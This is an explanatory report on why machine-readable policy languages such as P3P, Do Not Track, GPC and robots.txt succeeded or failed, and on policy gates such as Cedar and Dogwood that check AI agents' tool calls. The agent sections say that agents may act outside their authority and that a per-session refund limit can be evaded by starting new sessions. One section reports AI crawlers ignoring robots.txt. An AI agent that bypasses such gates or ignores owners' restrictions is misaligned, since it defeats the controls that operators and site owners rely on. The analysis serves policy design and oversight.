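# Why machine-readable policy languages succeeded or failed, and what AI agents need from them

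## What is a machine-readable policy, and what counts as success?

A machine-readable policy is a set of rules about what someone may, must or must not do, written in a form that a program can process. Organisations use such policies to control who can open which files, to attach licence terms to a photograph or a dataset, and to publish what a website does with its visitors' data. The notation for writing them is called a policy language. Every policy language has a fixed syntax, and some also have a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each policy means, so that any two programs must reach the same answer about the same policy.

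Standards bodies have worked on machine-readable policy languages for about a quarter of a century. By October 2000 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, was drafting the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a format for websites' privacy practices. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), for terms on the use of content, appeared as a W3C note in 2002. A few months later OASIS, an industry standards consortium, issued the first version of XACML, a language for access control. The history of these languages matters again because companies now let software agents built on language models send emails and move money, and they want rules for those agents. In March 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, made a system that checks agents' actions against formal policies generally available to its customers (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore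 is now generally available*, 2026).

### Rules, conditions, defaults and conflicts

W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) describes three kinds of rules. In one example, the owner of an online photo album lets another person display the album, which is a permission, and forbids the same person to archive it, which is a prohibition. The third kind is an obligation, which ODRL calls a "duty". It requires someone to perform an action, sometimes by a deadline. W3C's example is one party owing another 500 euros. A duty can also be a condition of a permission, as when a listener may play a song only after paying five euros.

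Most rules apply only under certain conditions, which are tests on facts such as the date, the amount or the identity of the person asking. For example, a permission to distribute a document might apply only before 1 January 2018. From that day on, the permission is still on file but no longer allows anything.

Suppose the other person wants to print the photo album. The owner allowed display and forbade archiving but never mentioned printing, so the answer depends on a default rule. A closed default refuses any action that no rule permits, while an open default allows any action that no rule prohibits. In a draft of ODRL, W3C (2016) chose the closed default. In a later draft, on the software that evaluates ODRL policies, W3C made the treatment of unmentioned actions an optional setting, so two programs with different settings could give opposite answers about printing.

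Rules can also conflict. For example, one policy may permit using a file while another prohibits printing it, which is a kind of use. A conflict rule then determines whether printing is allowed. ODRL gives the policy author three options: the permission overrides the prohibition, the prohibition overrides the permission, or the conflict voids the entire policy. The last is the default, so one contradiction can void permissions that were not in conflict. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) offers more options, including one in which the first applicable rule decides, so the order of the rules matters. Cedar, the language behind AWS's checks on agents, gives the author no choice. It denies any request that no policy permits, and a prohibition always overrides a permission.

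### Declared and enforced policies

P3P let a website publish its privacy practices in a standard format, which a browser could fetch and compare with the user's preferences. W3C (2000) acknowledged that P3P had no technical mechanism for making sure that sites followed their policies. If a shop promised not to pass on addresses, P3P itself could not stop it from doing so. Such a policy is a declared policy, a machine-readable statement of what a party does or wants that no technical mechanism enforces.

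A policy is enforced when a program checks it before an action and can block the action as a result. XACML is designed for this, with one component that evaluates each request and another that carries out the decision. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example for agents, in which only a user named John may use a refund tool, and only for amounts up to 500 dollars. If anyone else requests a refund, or John requests 800 dollars, the request never reaches the tool.

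The same rule can be declared or enforced, depending on how it is used. "We do not send customers' addresses to advertisers" is a declared policy on a website's privacy page. It becomes an enforced one if the company's mail server checks every outgoing message against it and holds back the ones that fail. W3C uses the term "policy monitoring" for an arrangement between the two, in which a program checks records of people's actions against the policy and reports violations. Monitoring happens too late to prevent violations, but it can give grounds for a penalty or a repair.

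### Agents, tool calls and written instructions

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more. By itself it can only produce text, so an LLM agent gives the model a means to act on a task. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, AWS engineer Marc Brooker (2026) defines an agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop. The model selects a step, a tool performs it, and the result goes back to the model to select the next step.

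Each such step is a tool call, a structured request to an outside program. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a guide to a policy language for agents, uses the example of a customer-service agent at a bank. The agent's refund call has three fields (an account, a charge and an amount), and the tool returns whether the refund went through. Because the fields have names and fixed types, and the model does not execute the call itself, a program outside the model can check each call against a policy before it runs. This program is a tool-call gate. AWS also runs its gate outside the agent's code, where, according to *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), the agent cannot intercept or manipulate the policies.

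The other way to govern an agent is to give it a natural-language specification, which is a set of rules for the model written in ordinary language. The specification may be part of the prompt (the text the model receives before it starts work), a company policy document, or a document that the model's developer publishes. It can include a rule like "be generous with long-standing customers", which has no obvious counterpart in Cedar. But the model has to interpret that rule, and no separate program makes the model follow it. AWS says one reason to check an agent's requests from outside the agent is that it may misinterpret business rules or act outside its authority.

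### Five rules for a customer-service agent

Suppose a shop puts an LLM agent in charge of returns and complaints, and gives it these rules:

1. It may refund up to 200 dollars for unopened goods.
2. Larger refunds need a manager's prior approval.
3. It must not send customer data outside the company.
4. If data has been sent outside anyway, it must report this within 24 hours.
5. It may waive the return fee when the customer has a good reason.

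A new employee would follow all five without much trouble. For software they are five quite different problems.

Rule 1 is a numeric limit, which is the easiest kind of rule to enforce because the amount is a field in the refund call and a gate need only compare two numbers. But the call doesn't show whether the goods are unopened unless someone designs the tool to include that, and even then somebody has to find out. The rule also depends on a default. An employee understands that a 150-dollar refund for an opened blender isn't allowed, although no rule forbids it. A program refuses that refund only if its default is closed, meaning that it denies anything the rules don't explicitly allow.

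Rule 2 depends on a prior event. The refund request looks the same whether or not a manager has agreed to it, so a gate that checks only the current request cannot decide. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar has this limitation. AWS released Dogwood in the summer of 2026 so that rules could refer to what an agent had already done. The bank in AWS's guide has nearly the same rule as the shop, but stricter. A refund above 500 dollars needs a supervisor's approval for that particular charge, recorded within the last 30 minutes. The shop's rule doesn't say which charge the approval must cover or how recent it must be. Read literally, it might let a manager's approval from last March for a different customer's purchase count for today's refund.

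Rule 3 concerns a data flow. Customer data can leave in an email, a web form or a note to a courier, and whether a message contains any depends on what the agent read earlier. InfoQ mentions that companies want a cruder rule for this purpose, under which an agent that has touched confidential data must stop contacting outside parties. That rule would be unworkable for the shop, because its customers are outside parties. Rule 3 is also too broad if read literally, since it forbids the agent to email a customer her own order number. Whoever wrote it presumably meant something narrower.

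Rule 4 imposes a duty after a breach. Such duties pose particular problems in deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission. ODRL can express this duty as a remedy. In W3C's example, a company that indexes a dataset despite the owner's prohibition must then anonymise the data. Enforcing the rule is harder than writing it, because a gate can only allow or refuse a call and can't make an agent send a report it never tries to send. Rules about what must eventually happen were still on Dogwood's roadmap when InfoQ described the release.

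That leaves rule 5, a vague standard. No field in any tool call holds the value "good reason". A gate could cap the fee or limit the number of waivers in an hour, but it couldn't distinguish a bereavement from a change of mind. AWS discusses a similar requirement, that an agent act in the customer's best financial interest, and concludes that it belongs in the agent's instructions, evaluations and training, because it contains no condition an authorisation engine could check. The shop must either put rule 5 in the prompt and rely on the model's judgement, or leave the decision to a human.

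### Four tests of success

Network protocols are a related kind of standard. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), a memo from the Internet Architecture Board, calls a protocol successful if it meets its original goals and is widely deployed. The memo's signs of failure are that no mainstream software supports the protocol, no devices have it switched on, or nobody uses it.

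These measures are good evidence that a protocol works, because if millions of machines exchange mail over it, the mail is evidently arriving. They are weaker evidence for policies. A deployment count would include as successes a website whose published privacy policy is false and a company whose policy engine has rules that permit everything. Judging success therefore requires four separate questions.

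The first is adoption, meaning whether anyone built software for the language and whether people outside its design committee wrote policies in it. Thaler and Aboba's distinction between support, deployment and use matters here because a language can have plenty of support but little use.

Second, did people write the policies correctly? A declared policy is correct if it matches what the party does, and an enforced one is correct if the code expresses the rule its author intended. Small mistakes are easy to make. AWS's refund example states a limit of "$500 or less", but the Cedar policy printed beneath it permits only amounts below $500, so John cannot refund exactly $500. The policy is valid Cedar, so a syntax checker would not catch the mistake. AWS explains in its guide to Dogwood that software can confirm that a policy is well formed and uses the right names, but only a person can confirm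 that it means what its author intended.

The third question is whether the policy is enforced. Enforcement requires a program that checks every relevant action against the policy beforehand and can block those that violate it. If an agent can reach the payments system without going through that program, the policy is not enforced.

The last test is whether the policy changed what happened. It is the hardest to apply because it requires a comparison with what people or agents would have done without the policy. Enforcing a policy does not guarantee that it has an effect. Dogwood can limit an agent to three refunds an hour, but AWS's *Temporal policies* cautions that the count covers a single session, that the caller supplies the session's identifier, and that a new session starts from zero. A caller that keeps starting new sessions could therefore exceed three refunds an hour even if the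 gate applies the limit correctly every time. Conversely, a declared policy that no program checks may still change a company's conduct if a regulator or a court treats it as a promise.

All four judgements have to take a language's age into account. Thaler and Aboba would wait five to ten years before calling an average protocol a failure, since every protocol starts with no software and no users. P3P, XACML and ODRL are well past that age. Dogwood is only a few months old, so for now it is easier to find out what it can express than what difference it makes.

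## Why did P3P fail?

P3P's designers wanted to spare people the work of reading privacy policies. *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2012), by Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist who helped write the standard, cites an estimate that a person would spend 244 hours a year reading the policies of the websites she visits if she read each one once a year. W3C began developing P3P in 1997, when the US Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, were taking an interest in online privacy. In early plans, browsers would negotiate with websites over the use of data, and users might get a discount for sharing theirs. W3C dropped the negotiation, mainly because it was complicated to build and few companies wanted it, and published version 1.0 in 2002.

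### How a browser read a policy

To adopt P3P, a website translated its written privacy policy into XML, a text format that labels each piece of information with a tag, and put the file on its server. A browser that supported P3P looked for an index file, usually at a standard address, and used it to find and fetch the policy that covered the page.

The format resembled a multiple-choice form. For each set of data, the site selected from 17 data categories, 12 purposes, 6 types of recipient and 5 types of retention. The categories included online contact details, purchases and health, and the purposes included providing the service and telemarketing. Recipients ranged from the site's own contractors to the general public, and retention ranged from a single visit to indefinite. Sites could mark a purpose as opt-in or opt-out. They declared only what they did, so leaving out telemarketing was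 in effect a promise not to make marketing calls.

A browser that uses P3P can read a site's privacy policy but can't check whether the policy is true. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of Claudia, who wants a warning whenever a site asks for her telephone number. At the checkout of an online shop, her browser reads in the policy that the shop collects the number, and it displays a warning. If Claudia wanted a warning only when the shop would pass the number on or use it for something other than her order, the browser would display nothing, because the policy says the shop will use her data only for the order.

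Fetching a full policy takes time, so P3P also had a short form for cookies, the small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer, often to recognise her when she returns. This "compact policy" was a string of three- and four-character codes, called tokens, which the server sent along with the cookie. A site that used one had to publish a full policy as well. An online bookshop might have sent this:

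`CAO CUR CONo OUR IND ONL PUR`

Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, provide a key to the tokens. Going by that key, the bookshop is making seven statements:

| Token | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CAO | Customers can see their contact details and some of the other information we have about them |
| CUR | We use the data to provide the service the customer asked for |
| CONo | We also use it for marketing by email or post, unless the customer opts out |
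| OUR | We share it only with companies that help us fulfil requests and may not use it for anything else |
| IND | We may keep it indefinitely |
| ONL | It includes an email address or other online contact details |
| PUR | It includes purchases and payment methods |

The small "o" in `CONo` stands for opt-out. Without it, the shop would be declaring that it sends marketing to everyone and lets nobody refuse.

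### Internet Explorer's cookie filter

That letter could determine whether a cookie reached the user's computer. In March 2001, Microsoft (2001) announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 6, would use compact policies to filter cookies. The filter was strictest with third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the site the user is visiting. Advertising networks rely on these cookies to track people across sites.

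By default, the browser blocked all third-party cookies that arrived without a compact policy or with an "unsatisfactory" one, meaning that the company used personally identifiable information for secondary purposes without giving the user a choice. It accepted a site's own cookies even without a policy, but if the policy was unsatisfactory, it kept them only until the end of the session. The browser would therefore accept the bookshop's cookie even on other companies' sites, but would block it there if the policy contained `CON` instead of `CONo`.

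Advertisers quickly noticed the new browser's effects. BetaNews's *IE6 Privacy Features Cause Advertising Headache* quotes an internal AOL document warning that the browser was blocking AOL's cookies and showing users error pages. Few people change a browser's default settings, so companies that depended on third-party cookies had to send a compact policy. Cranor credits Microsoft's decision for P3P's spread among advertising networks, and reports that about a third of the most popular websites adopted P3P.

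P3P did best where a browser or a law gave sites a reason to use it, and elsewhere it spread slowly. *P3P Deployment on Websites* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) found policies at 10% of the sites in typical search results and 21% of those in searches for products. It also rechecked several lists of sites from a 2003 study. By 2006, adoption had barely changed or had fallen on the lists of popular and shopping sites, but it had risen from 2% to 32% on a list of US government sites, probably because a 2002 law required federal agencies to post machine-readable privacy policies.

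### How nonsense passed the check

The filter compared each compact policy with a list of unacceptable token combinations. Microsoft's *Privacy Templates*, documentation for the mobile version of the browser, describes the procedure. Each rule specifies an action and the tokens that must be present, and sometimes tokens that must be absent. If several rules match, the browser takes the strictest action. If none match, it accepts the cookie.

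Accepting an unrecognized policy is an open default, whereas later access-control languages chose a closed one. Oddly, Internet Explorer applied a closed default when the policy was missing. It blocked a third-party cookie that came with no policy but accepted the same cookie if the policy consisted of random letters.

P3P failed partly because of the standard itself. Under a 2001 update, software was supposed to ignore any token in a policy that it did not recognise. This is a common way to keep old software working when a format gains new terms, and Reagle (2001), who worked on P3P at W3C, wrote on its mailing list that the approach seemed sound to him. But P3P sites declared only what they did with data, so an empty policy meant that the site did nothing with it. If a policy contained only invented tokens, software would ignore them all and treat the policy as empty. Microsoft's *Strict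 P3P Validation* (2013) says that P3P-compliant browsers would read such a policy this way.

The P3P standard required a site's compact policy to include at least one token each for access, purpose, recipient, retention and category of data, unless the site declared that it kept no identifiable data. A browser could have rejected empty policies by checking for these tokens, but Internet Explorer didn't check.

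### How many policies were wrong

Leon and colleagues checked P3P compact policies for errors that software can detect without knowing what a site actually does: undefined tokens, missing tokens, and tokens that contradict each other, as when a site claims to keep no identifiable data but also lists email addresses among the data it collects. They assembled 55,636 web addresses, most of them from the cache of Privacy Finder, a search engine that looked up sites' P3P policies. The rest came from lists of the 100 most visited sites, advertising networks, and sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe. In August 2010, their software visited the addresses and collected compact policies from 33,139 sites.

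The study found errors in the compact policies of 11,176 sites, or 34% of those it examined. Of the 100 most visited sites, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those contained errors. Only 21% of all the sites examined had published the full policy that the standard required. Some large web hosts served the same faulty policy on thousands of sites, which inflates the total, but counting by domain still gives an error rate of 24%.

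Under its default setting, Internet Explorer would have allowed cookies for 98% of the faulty policies and nearly all the correct ones. It would have blocked cookies for 381 of the 33,139 policies.

Many sites seem to have passed because they copied a string that the browser would accept, not necessarily because they treated their visitors' data well. The researchers found the sources of the most common strings by searching the web. A Microsoft support page recommended `CAO PSA OUR` to developers whose own pages the browser was mistaking for third-party content. The string has no token for retention or for the category of data, yet 2,756 sites used it, accounting for a quarter of all the faulty policies. A blog post on the O'Reilly technology site offered a longer string, with the promise that it "enables your cookie to survive any privacy setting", and 4,360 sites used it.

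The software detected no errors in the O'Reilly string, so it counted all 4,360 sites as correct. The researchers then looked for written privacy policies at 30 of these sites. They found none at 15, and the policies at the other 15 did not match the string. The true share of misleading policies must therefore have been well above 34%.

Some of the errors were honest mistakes rather than attempts to get round the filter. Some administrators swapped two letters of a token or used one from an early draft of the standard. Sites that contradicted themselves about telemarketing or identifiable data were more likely than average to have a full policy, which suggests they were trying to comply and had misunderstood the terms. Sites with undefined or missing tokens seldom had a full policy.

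Cranor and colleagues found syntax errors in 73% of the 14,720 full P3P policies they checked, but only 9% of the policies had errors serious enough to prevent software from evaluating them. The most common error was a reference to an outdated version of the format.

Their comparison of P3P policies with written ones is more damaging. It found conflicts at all 21 of the popular sites it covered. Eleven sites disclosed in their written policies that they shared data with third parties, in some cases only if users opted in, but omitted this from their P3P policies. Wachovia, a bank, let customers open accounts online, yet its P3P policy stated that it collected no contact details or government identification numbers. Its written policy said that it had no P3P policy. By contrast, Yahoo's P3P policy stated that the company might collect health and political information, which its written policy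 never mentioned.

A mismatch between a site's P3P policy and its written policy doesn't show which is true, and the P3P policy sometimes disclosed more. Twelve of the 21 sites said only in P3P how long they kept data, because the format required an answer. Even these answers were unreliable. Eleven of the 21 sites chose an option that required a published timetable for deleting data, and none had one.

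### Amazon, Facebook and Google

The biggest companies did the least to disguise what they were doing. In 2010 Amazon's compact policy was a single invented token, "AMZN". Facebook's was "HONK" in 2009 and `DSP LAW` by 2010, two real tokens about resolving disputes, with nothing about data. After the study by Leon and colleagues was published, Facebook replaced them with an English sentence saying that it had no P3P policy. Google's compact policy began "This is not a P3P policy!" and linked to an explanation. Internet Explorer parsed these sentences as strings of unknown tokens, so it accepted the cookies. In a 2012 blog post, Cranor argued that Google's text was still a P3P policy, and a deceptive one, because P3P is a code meant to be read by software, not people.

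In February 2012 Microsoft publicly accused Google of bypassing Internet Explorer users' privacy settings. Google answered that it was impractical to comply with Microsoft's request and still offer modern web features. Benton's *Google says IE privacy policy is impractical in modern Web* gives Google's examples as Facebook's "Like" buttons and signing in to other sites with a Google account, both of which need third-party cookies.

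This defence was partly true. Cranor thinks an accurate compact policy would probably have led Internet Explorer to block Facebook's third-party cookies, for two reasons. The compact format lumped all of a site's data together, which made its practices look worse than they were. Facebook also gave users no way to opt out of tracking. It could have offered one, since the filter accepted cookies from companies that did, as the bookshop's `CONo` does. Instead, it used a meaningless policy, which got its cookies accepted without an opt-out.

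Microsoft could have closed the gap by rejecting policies with undefined tokens. Internet Explorer 10 and 11 did include such a check, according to Microsoft, but users had to turn it on in the advanced settings.

### What regulators and courts did

False P3P policies carried a legal risk in theory. At a W3C workshop in November 2002, panellists from the European Commission, the Ontario privacy commissioner and the New York attorney general's office said that a P3P policy binds a company just as its written policy does. The FTC had already acted against companies with deceptive written policies, and Leon and colleagues believed that its powers extended to machine-readable ones. But as of June 2012, Cranor knew of no public enforcement action over P3P anywhere. After the 2010 study found errors at 134 sites carrying TRUSTe's seal, the private certifier acknowledged that it did not routinely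 review P3P policies and did not expect to start.

In March 2011, users brought a class action alleging that Amazon's compact policy circumvented browsers' privacy settings. The judge dismissed it that December, largely because the plaintiffs had not alleged any harm, but in June 2012 allowed one claim in a revised complaint to proceed. Plaintiffs also sued Facebook and Google in 2012, and the court file in the Facebook case includes the study by Leon and colleagues. The first Amazon ruling suggests that it is difficult to rely on private lawsuits to keep declared policies accurate, because a false statement about cookies may mislead millions of people without costing any one of them an amount that a court will recognise.

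### Competing explanations

Cranor attributes P3P's failure to a lack of incentives and enforcement. By the time W3C published P3P in 2002, government pressure on companies had eased and most had lost interest. The main remaining incentive was the cookie filter, which rewarded policies for looking acceptable, whether or not they were true. In her 2012 post, Cranor concludes that stronger incentives to adopt a standard also give companies more reason to cheat, so they have to come with penalties. She saw the problem recurring with Do Not Track, a simpler signal that some companies had already announced they would bypass in Internet Explorer.

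The adoption figures support the incentives explanation. The enforcement explanation is harder to test because no regulator ever punished a false P3P policy, which leaves no case for comparison. Low compliance with the federal mandate is a hint that enforcement mattered. Several years after Congress passed the law, only 39% of the .gov pages that Cranor and colleagues found in search results had a P3P policy.

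Rigo Wenning, a W3C lawyer and one of P3P's editors, said on a podcast, "We did not manage to convince the browsers, that's the big failure" (Out-Law News, 2009). Firefox, Safari and Chrome never implemented P3P. Internet Explorer could translate a site's full policy into plain language, but only if the user found "Privacy Report" in a menu. When it blocked a cookie, it showed a small icon of an eye with a no-entry sign. Cranor asked hundreds of people at her talks about the icon, and almost nobody knew what it meant, except in groups of privacy experts. W3C closed the working group in 2006 for lack of industry support and retired the standard in 2018.

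A laboratory study that Cranor describes suggests a better interface would have mattered. She and her colleagues had 89 people use a search engine to buy two products with their own credit cards. The shops with the best privacy policies charged the most. When the search results included no privacy information, most participants bought from the cheapest shop. When the search engine rated each shop's privacy with a row of green boxes, a significant number paid extra for better privacy, especially for a product they might not want others to know about. An interface like that could have given shops a commercial reason to adopt P3P, so Wenning's explanation is partly a version of Cranor's. It would also have given shops a reason to exaggerate their privacy protections. Wachovia's inaccurate policy appeared to meet even the search engine's strictest privacy setting, so users would have seen the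 bank recommended.

Other critics blamed the vocabulary, calling it both too complicated and too crude. The working group considered about three dozen kinds of recipient before settling on six, and Cranor later found that users needed only three. Many commercial sites declared that they kept data for "historical preservation", an option intended for government archives. Amazon eventually adopted a syntactically valid compact policy but refused to write a full one, saying the format's "binary limitations" kept it from expressing its practices. Wenning (2012) defended the complexity, arguing that P3P statements were legally enforceable, so they had to be correct, and that required detail. Cranor adds that few critics gave a concrete example of something the full vocabulary could not express.

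P3P's vocabulary explains many of the honest mistakes, but not the use of "HONK". The crudeness of compact policies gave companies like Facebook another reason to avoid them. Cranor and Wenning, who had both worked on P3P for years, thought the main cause of its failure lay outside the design. But the rule on unrecognised tokens was part of the design, and it made the evasion easier.

Several privacy advocates had opposed P3P from the start for a different reason. In 1999 one of them, Jason Catlett, wrote that industry groups were using it as "an excuse to delay the progress of genuine enforceable privacy rights" in the United States. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, criticized P3P in a report titled *Pretty Poor Privacy*. Supporters replied that P3P would complement privacy laws, not replace them. According to Harvard's *Privacy in Cyberspace*, the Center for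 Democracy and Technology, an early backer, conceded that P3P was "not a panacea for privacy" but saw an opportunity for progress.

The critics were right about at least some of the motives. World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures*, a history of self-regulation, says that companies took part partly to avoid legislation, and the United States still had no comprehensive privacy law in 2012. It is harder to show that P3P caused the delay, since Congress might not have passed such a law anyway. Companies also lost interest in P3P once government pressure eased, which suggests that P3P depended on the threat of regulation more than it prevented regulation.

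The supporters' reply depended on someone else enforcing P3P, and the specification by Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues also left enforcement to laws and self-regulatory programmes. The FTC had a law it could have used but didn't, and TRUSTe, the best-known of the programmes, never checked.

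## Why did simpler web signals fare differently?

To publish a P3P policy, a company had to choose among dozens of terms, and many companies chose wrongly or didn't try. In 2012 Wenning drew a lesson from this for his W3C colleagues working on Do Not Track, a signal with a single setting. He told them that browser developers like very simple concepts and won't implement anything else. The later Global Privacy Control (GPC) is just as short, and robots.txt, which is older than P3P, often takes only a few lines. Although all three are declared policies, search engines obeyed robots.txt for decades without being legally required to, Do Not Track failed, and ignoring GPC has cost at least one company more than a million dollars.

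### The same signal with and without a law

A browser with Do Not Track switched on added this line to its requests:

`DNT: 1`

A browser with GPC switched on adds this one:

`Sec-GPC: 1`

The user's browser sends Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control (GPC) signals to the website and to any other company whose content the page loads, such as an advertising network. Each signal carries one bit of information. With Do Not Track the user objects to tracking, and with GPC she objects to the sale and sharing of her data.

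According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, every major browser adopted Do Not Track after it was proposed in 2009, but no law ever required companies to honour it. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, blame its failure on this reliance on self-regulation.

GPC is backed by the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives Californians the right to opt out of the sale or sharing of their personal information. The Act's regulations recognise GPC as a way to use that right. According to *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026), the Act applies to businesses that earn at least 25 million dollars a year, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or earn at least half their revenue from selling such data. Once these businesses receive the signal, they must stop selling and sharing the user's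 data, though they may still pass it to contractors who agree not to use it for their own purposes. By November 2025, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey also required businesses to respect GPC (*Technical Report*, 2025). *Navigating Global Privacy Control's Not-So-Simple Implementation* counts ten states by the end of that year, including those whose laws accept similar signals.

Comparing Do Not Track with Global Privacy Control (GPC) is about as close to a controlled experiment as the history of policy languages offers. Both signals have the same sender, the same recipients and the same amount of content. Do Not Track had wider browser support, since only some browsers and extensions have implemented GPC. If simplicity were enough for a signal to succeed, Do Not Track should have done at least as well as GPC.

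Besides adding a penalty, the law gave the bit a meaning. W3C's group had divided Do Not Track into a document on how to express the signal and another on how to comply with it. Wenning thought the second could safely be complicated, because only policy specialists would have to read it. For GPC, California's legislators and regulators in effect wrote that second document, with definitions, thresholds and exceptions. The signal is simple because much of the detail that P3P's designers tried to put in a vocabulary is now in a statute. The comparison also spans more than a decade in which many states passed privacy laws, so we can't tell from it how much of GPC's success comes from the penalty alone.

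### What the penalties have achieved

No regulator ever took public action over a false P3P policy. California's attorney general fined the cosmetics retailer Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 for ignoring GPC, and Disney later paid $2.75 million under the same Act, according to *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. The attorneys general of Colorado and Connecticut have also brought GPC cases. In November 2026, *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) described a $910,986 settlement between California's privacy agency and the company Polaris. Polaris had ignored browser signals, and the agency saw the company's "Decline All" button trigger a Meta tracking pixel, a tiny image that reports a visit. The joint investigation also led to Minnesota's first enforcement action under its privacy law.

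Since January 2026, California has also required websites to confirm to users that their GPC signal has been honoured, though Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, complains that many cookie banners do this in the most confusing way possible. From 2027, the state will require every browser to include the signal. P3P's supporters had to rely on persuasion, and they never persuaded the makers of Firefox, Safari or Chrome.

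Compliance with Global Privacy Control (GPC) is still poor. For *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) crawled 11,708 sites. Some of these sites showed signs of selling or sharing data and also recorded a visitor's opt-out status in a form that software could read. Of those, 44% consistently recorded the crawler's GPC signal as an opt-out in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024.

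Recording an opt-out doesn't mean that anyone acts on it. Aziz and Wilson crawled 7,896 sites four times from Californian addresses in late 2025. The first crawler did not opt out. The others opted out through GPC, the sites' consent software, and the advertising industry's own formats for passing on a user's choice. Without an opt-out, 84.7% of sites loaded something from at least one known advertiser, compared with 84.5% with GPC. The number of advertising resources, including tracking pixels, fell only slightly whichever method the crawler used. Part of the reason is that 82.7% of the advertisers never received the user's choice in either of the industry's formats.

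A crawler can detect that an advertisement has loaded but not what the advertiser then does with the data, so these figures don't measure illegal sales. They do suggest that a user who switches on GPC will notice little difference and avoid little tracking. Cranor argued in 2012 that standard privacy signals would continue to fail users without usable choices and proper enforcement. GPC now has a good deal of both and has done better than Do Not Track, but most of the tracking technology still runs.

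### Why crawlers obeyed robots.txt

Robots.txt works in the opposite direction, from the website to the software that visits it. Martijn Koster introduced the convention in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, made it a standard in 2022. The site's owner puts a text file at a fixed address, and a crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, should read it before fetching anything else. Two lines can close a folder to every crawler:

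```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /restricted-data/
```

By default, a crawler may fetch anything that robots.txt doesn't mention. A site owner can set rules for a specific crawler by name, but a crawler reports its own name and can give a false one. Ignoring the rules has no automatic consequence. The file is not legally binding, although *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) mentions an argument that violations could have legal consequences. An owner who wants to stop a crawler has to block it by some other means.

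*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why search engines still complied. First, the file takes little effort for either side, since an owner needs only a text editor and crawler software comes with the code to read it. Second, the two sides had compatible interests. A search engine needs access to sites, sites want the visitors it sends, and it loses little by skipping pages that owners want kept out of its results. Scrapers that want as much data as possible have often ignored the file.

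AI companies have upset that bargain by taking pages without sending many visitors back. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew study of 900 American adults in March 2025, which found that when people saw an AI summary above their Google results, they clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. Many site owners had already started restricting AI crawlers. Between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt restrictions on these crawlers grew from almost nothing to cover more than 5% of the text in the web datasets that researchers examined, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

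### Whether AI crawlers obey it

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether bots obeyed robots.txt on a busy website at their university. They used four versions of the file for two weeks each. The original disallowed only three sets of pages. The second set a 30-second wait between requests, the third allowed most bots to visit only one folder, and the fourth disallowed the whole site for them. Eight bots, including Google's and Bing's, kept their access throughout at the university's request.

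The researchers then calculated what share of each bot's requests followed the rules. Under the complete ban, bots were allowed to request only robots.txt.

| Bot | Company | Had promised to obey | One folder open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
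| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

Some of the bad scores may come from impostors, because other scrapers use well-known bots' names to get past restrictions. Some bots may also have been slow to notice the change. Of the 47 bots in each of the two stricter tests, 15 never fetched the file.

Across all the bots, average compliance was 62% with the 30-second wait, 31% with the single folder and 26% with the complete ban. Part of that drop is an artefact, since a bot that seldom visits will leave 30 seconds between requests without trying. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that simple rules get obeyed, because the bots complied least with the complete ban, `Disallow: /`, which is about the simplest rule anyone could write. The stricter versions were no harder to follow in syntax,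 but obeying them meant giving up more.

Simplicity helps to get a signal into use, as it made robots.txt easy to publish and Do Not Track easy to add to a browser. Whether recipients honour the signal seems to depend on what they could lose by ignoring it. A search engine that ignored robots.txt could lose access to sites it needed, and a company that ignores GPC can lose money in a settlement, whereas an advertiser lost nothing by ignoring Do Not Track. A law can create that risk, and it may be the only thing that works on companies that profit from ignoring signals.

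### When an agent fetches a page for its user

An AI company may fetch pages to train a model, to build a search index, or to answer a question somebody has just asked its chatbot. The last use is growing fastest. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data in which crawling triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. The robots.txt standard doesn't mention such fetches, and AI companies disagree about whether its rules apply. OpenAI says its ChatGPT-User fetcher acts for a human, so robots.txt rules "may not apply". Anthropic promises to respect the file and makes no exception for users' requests. xAI's documentation leaves the question open.

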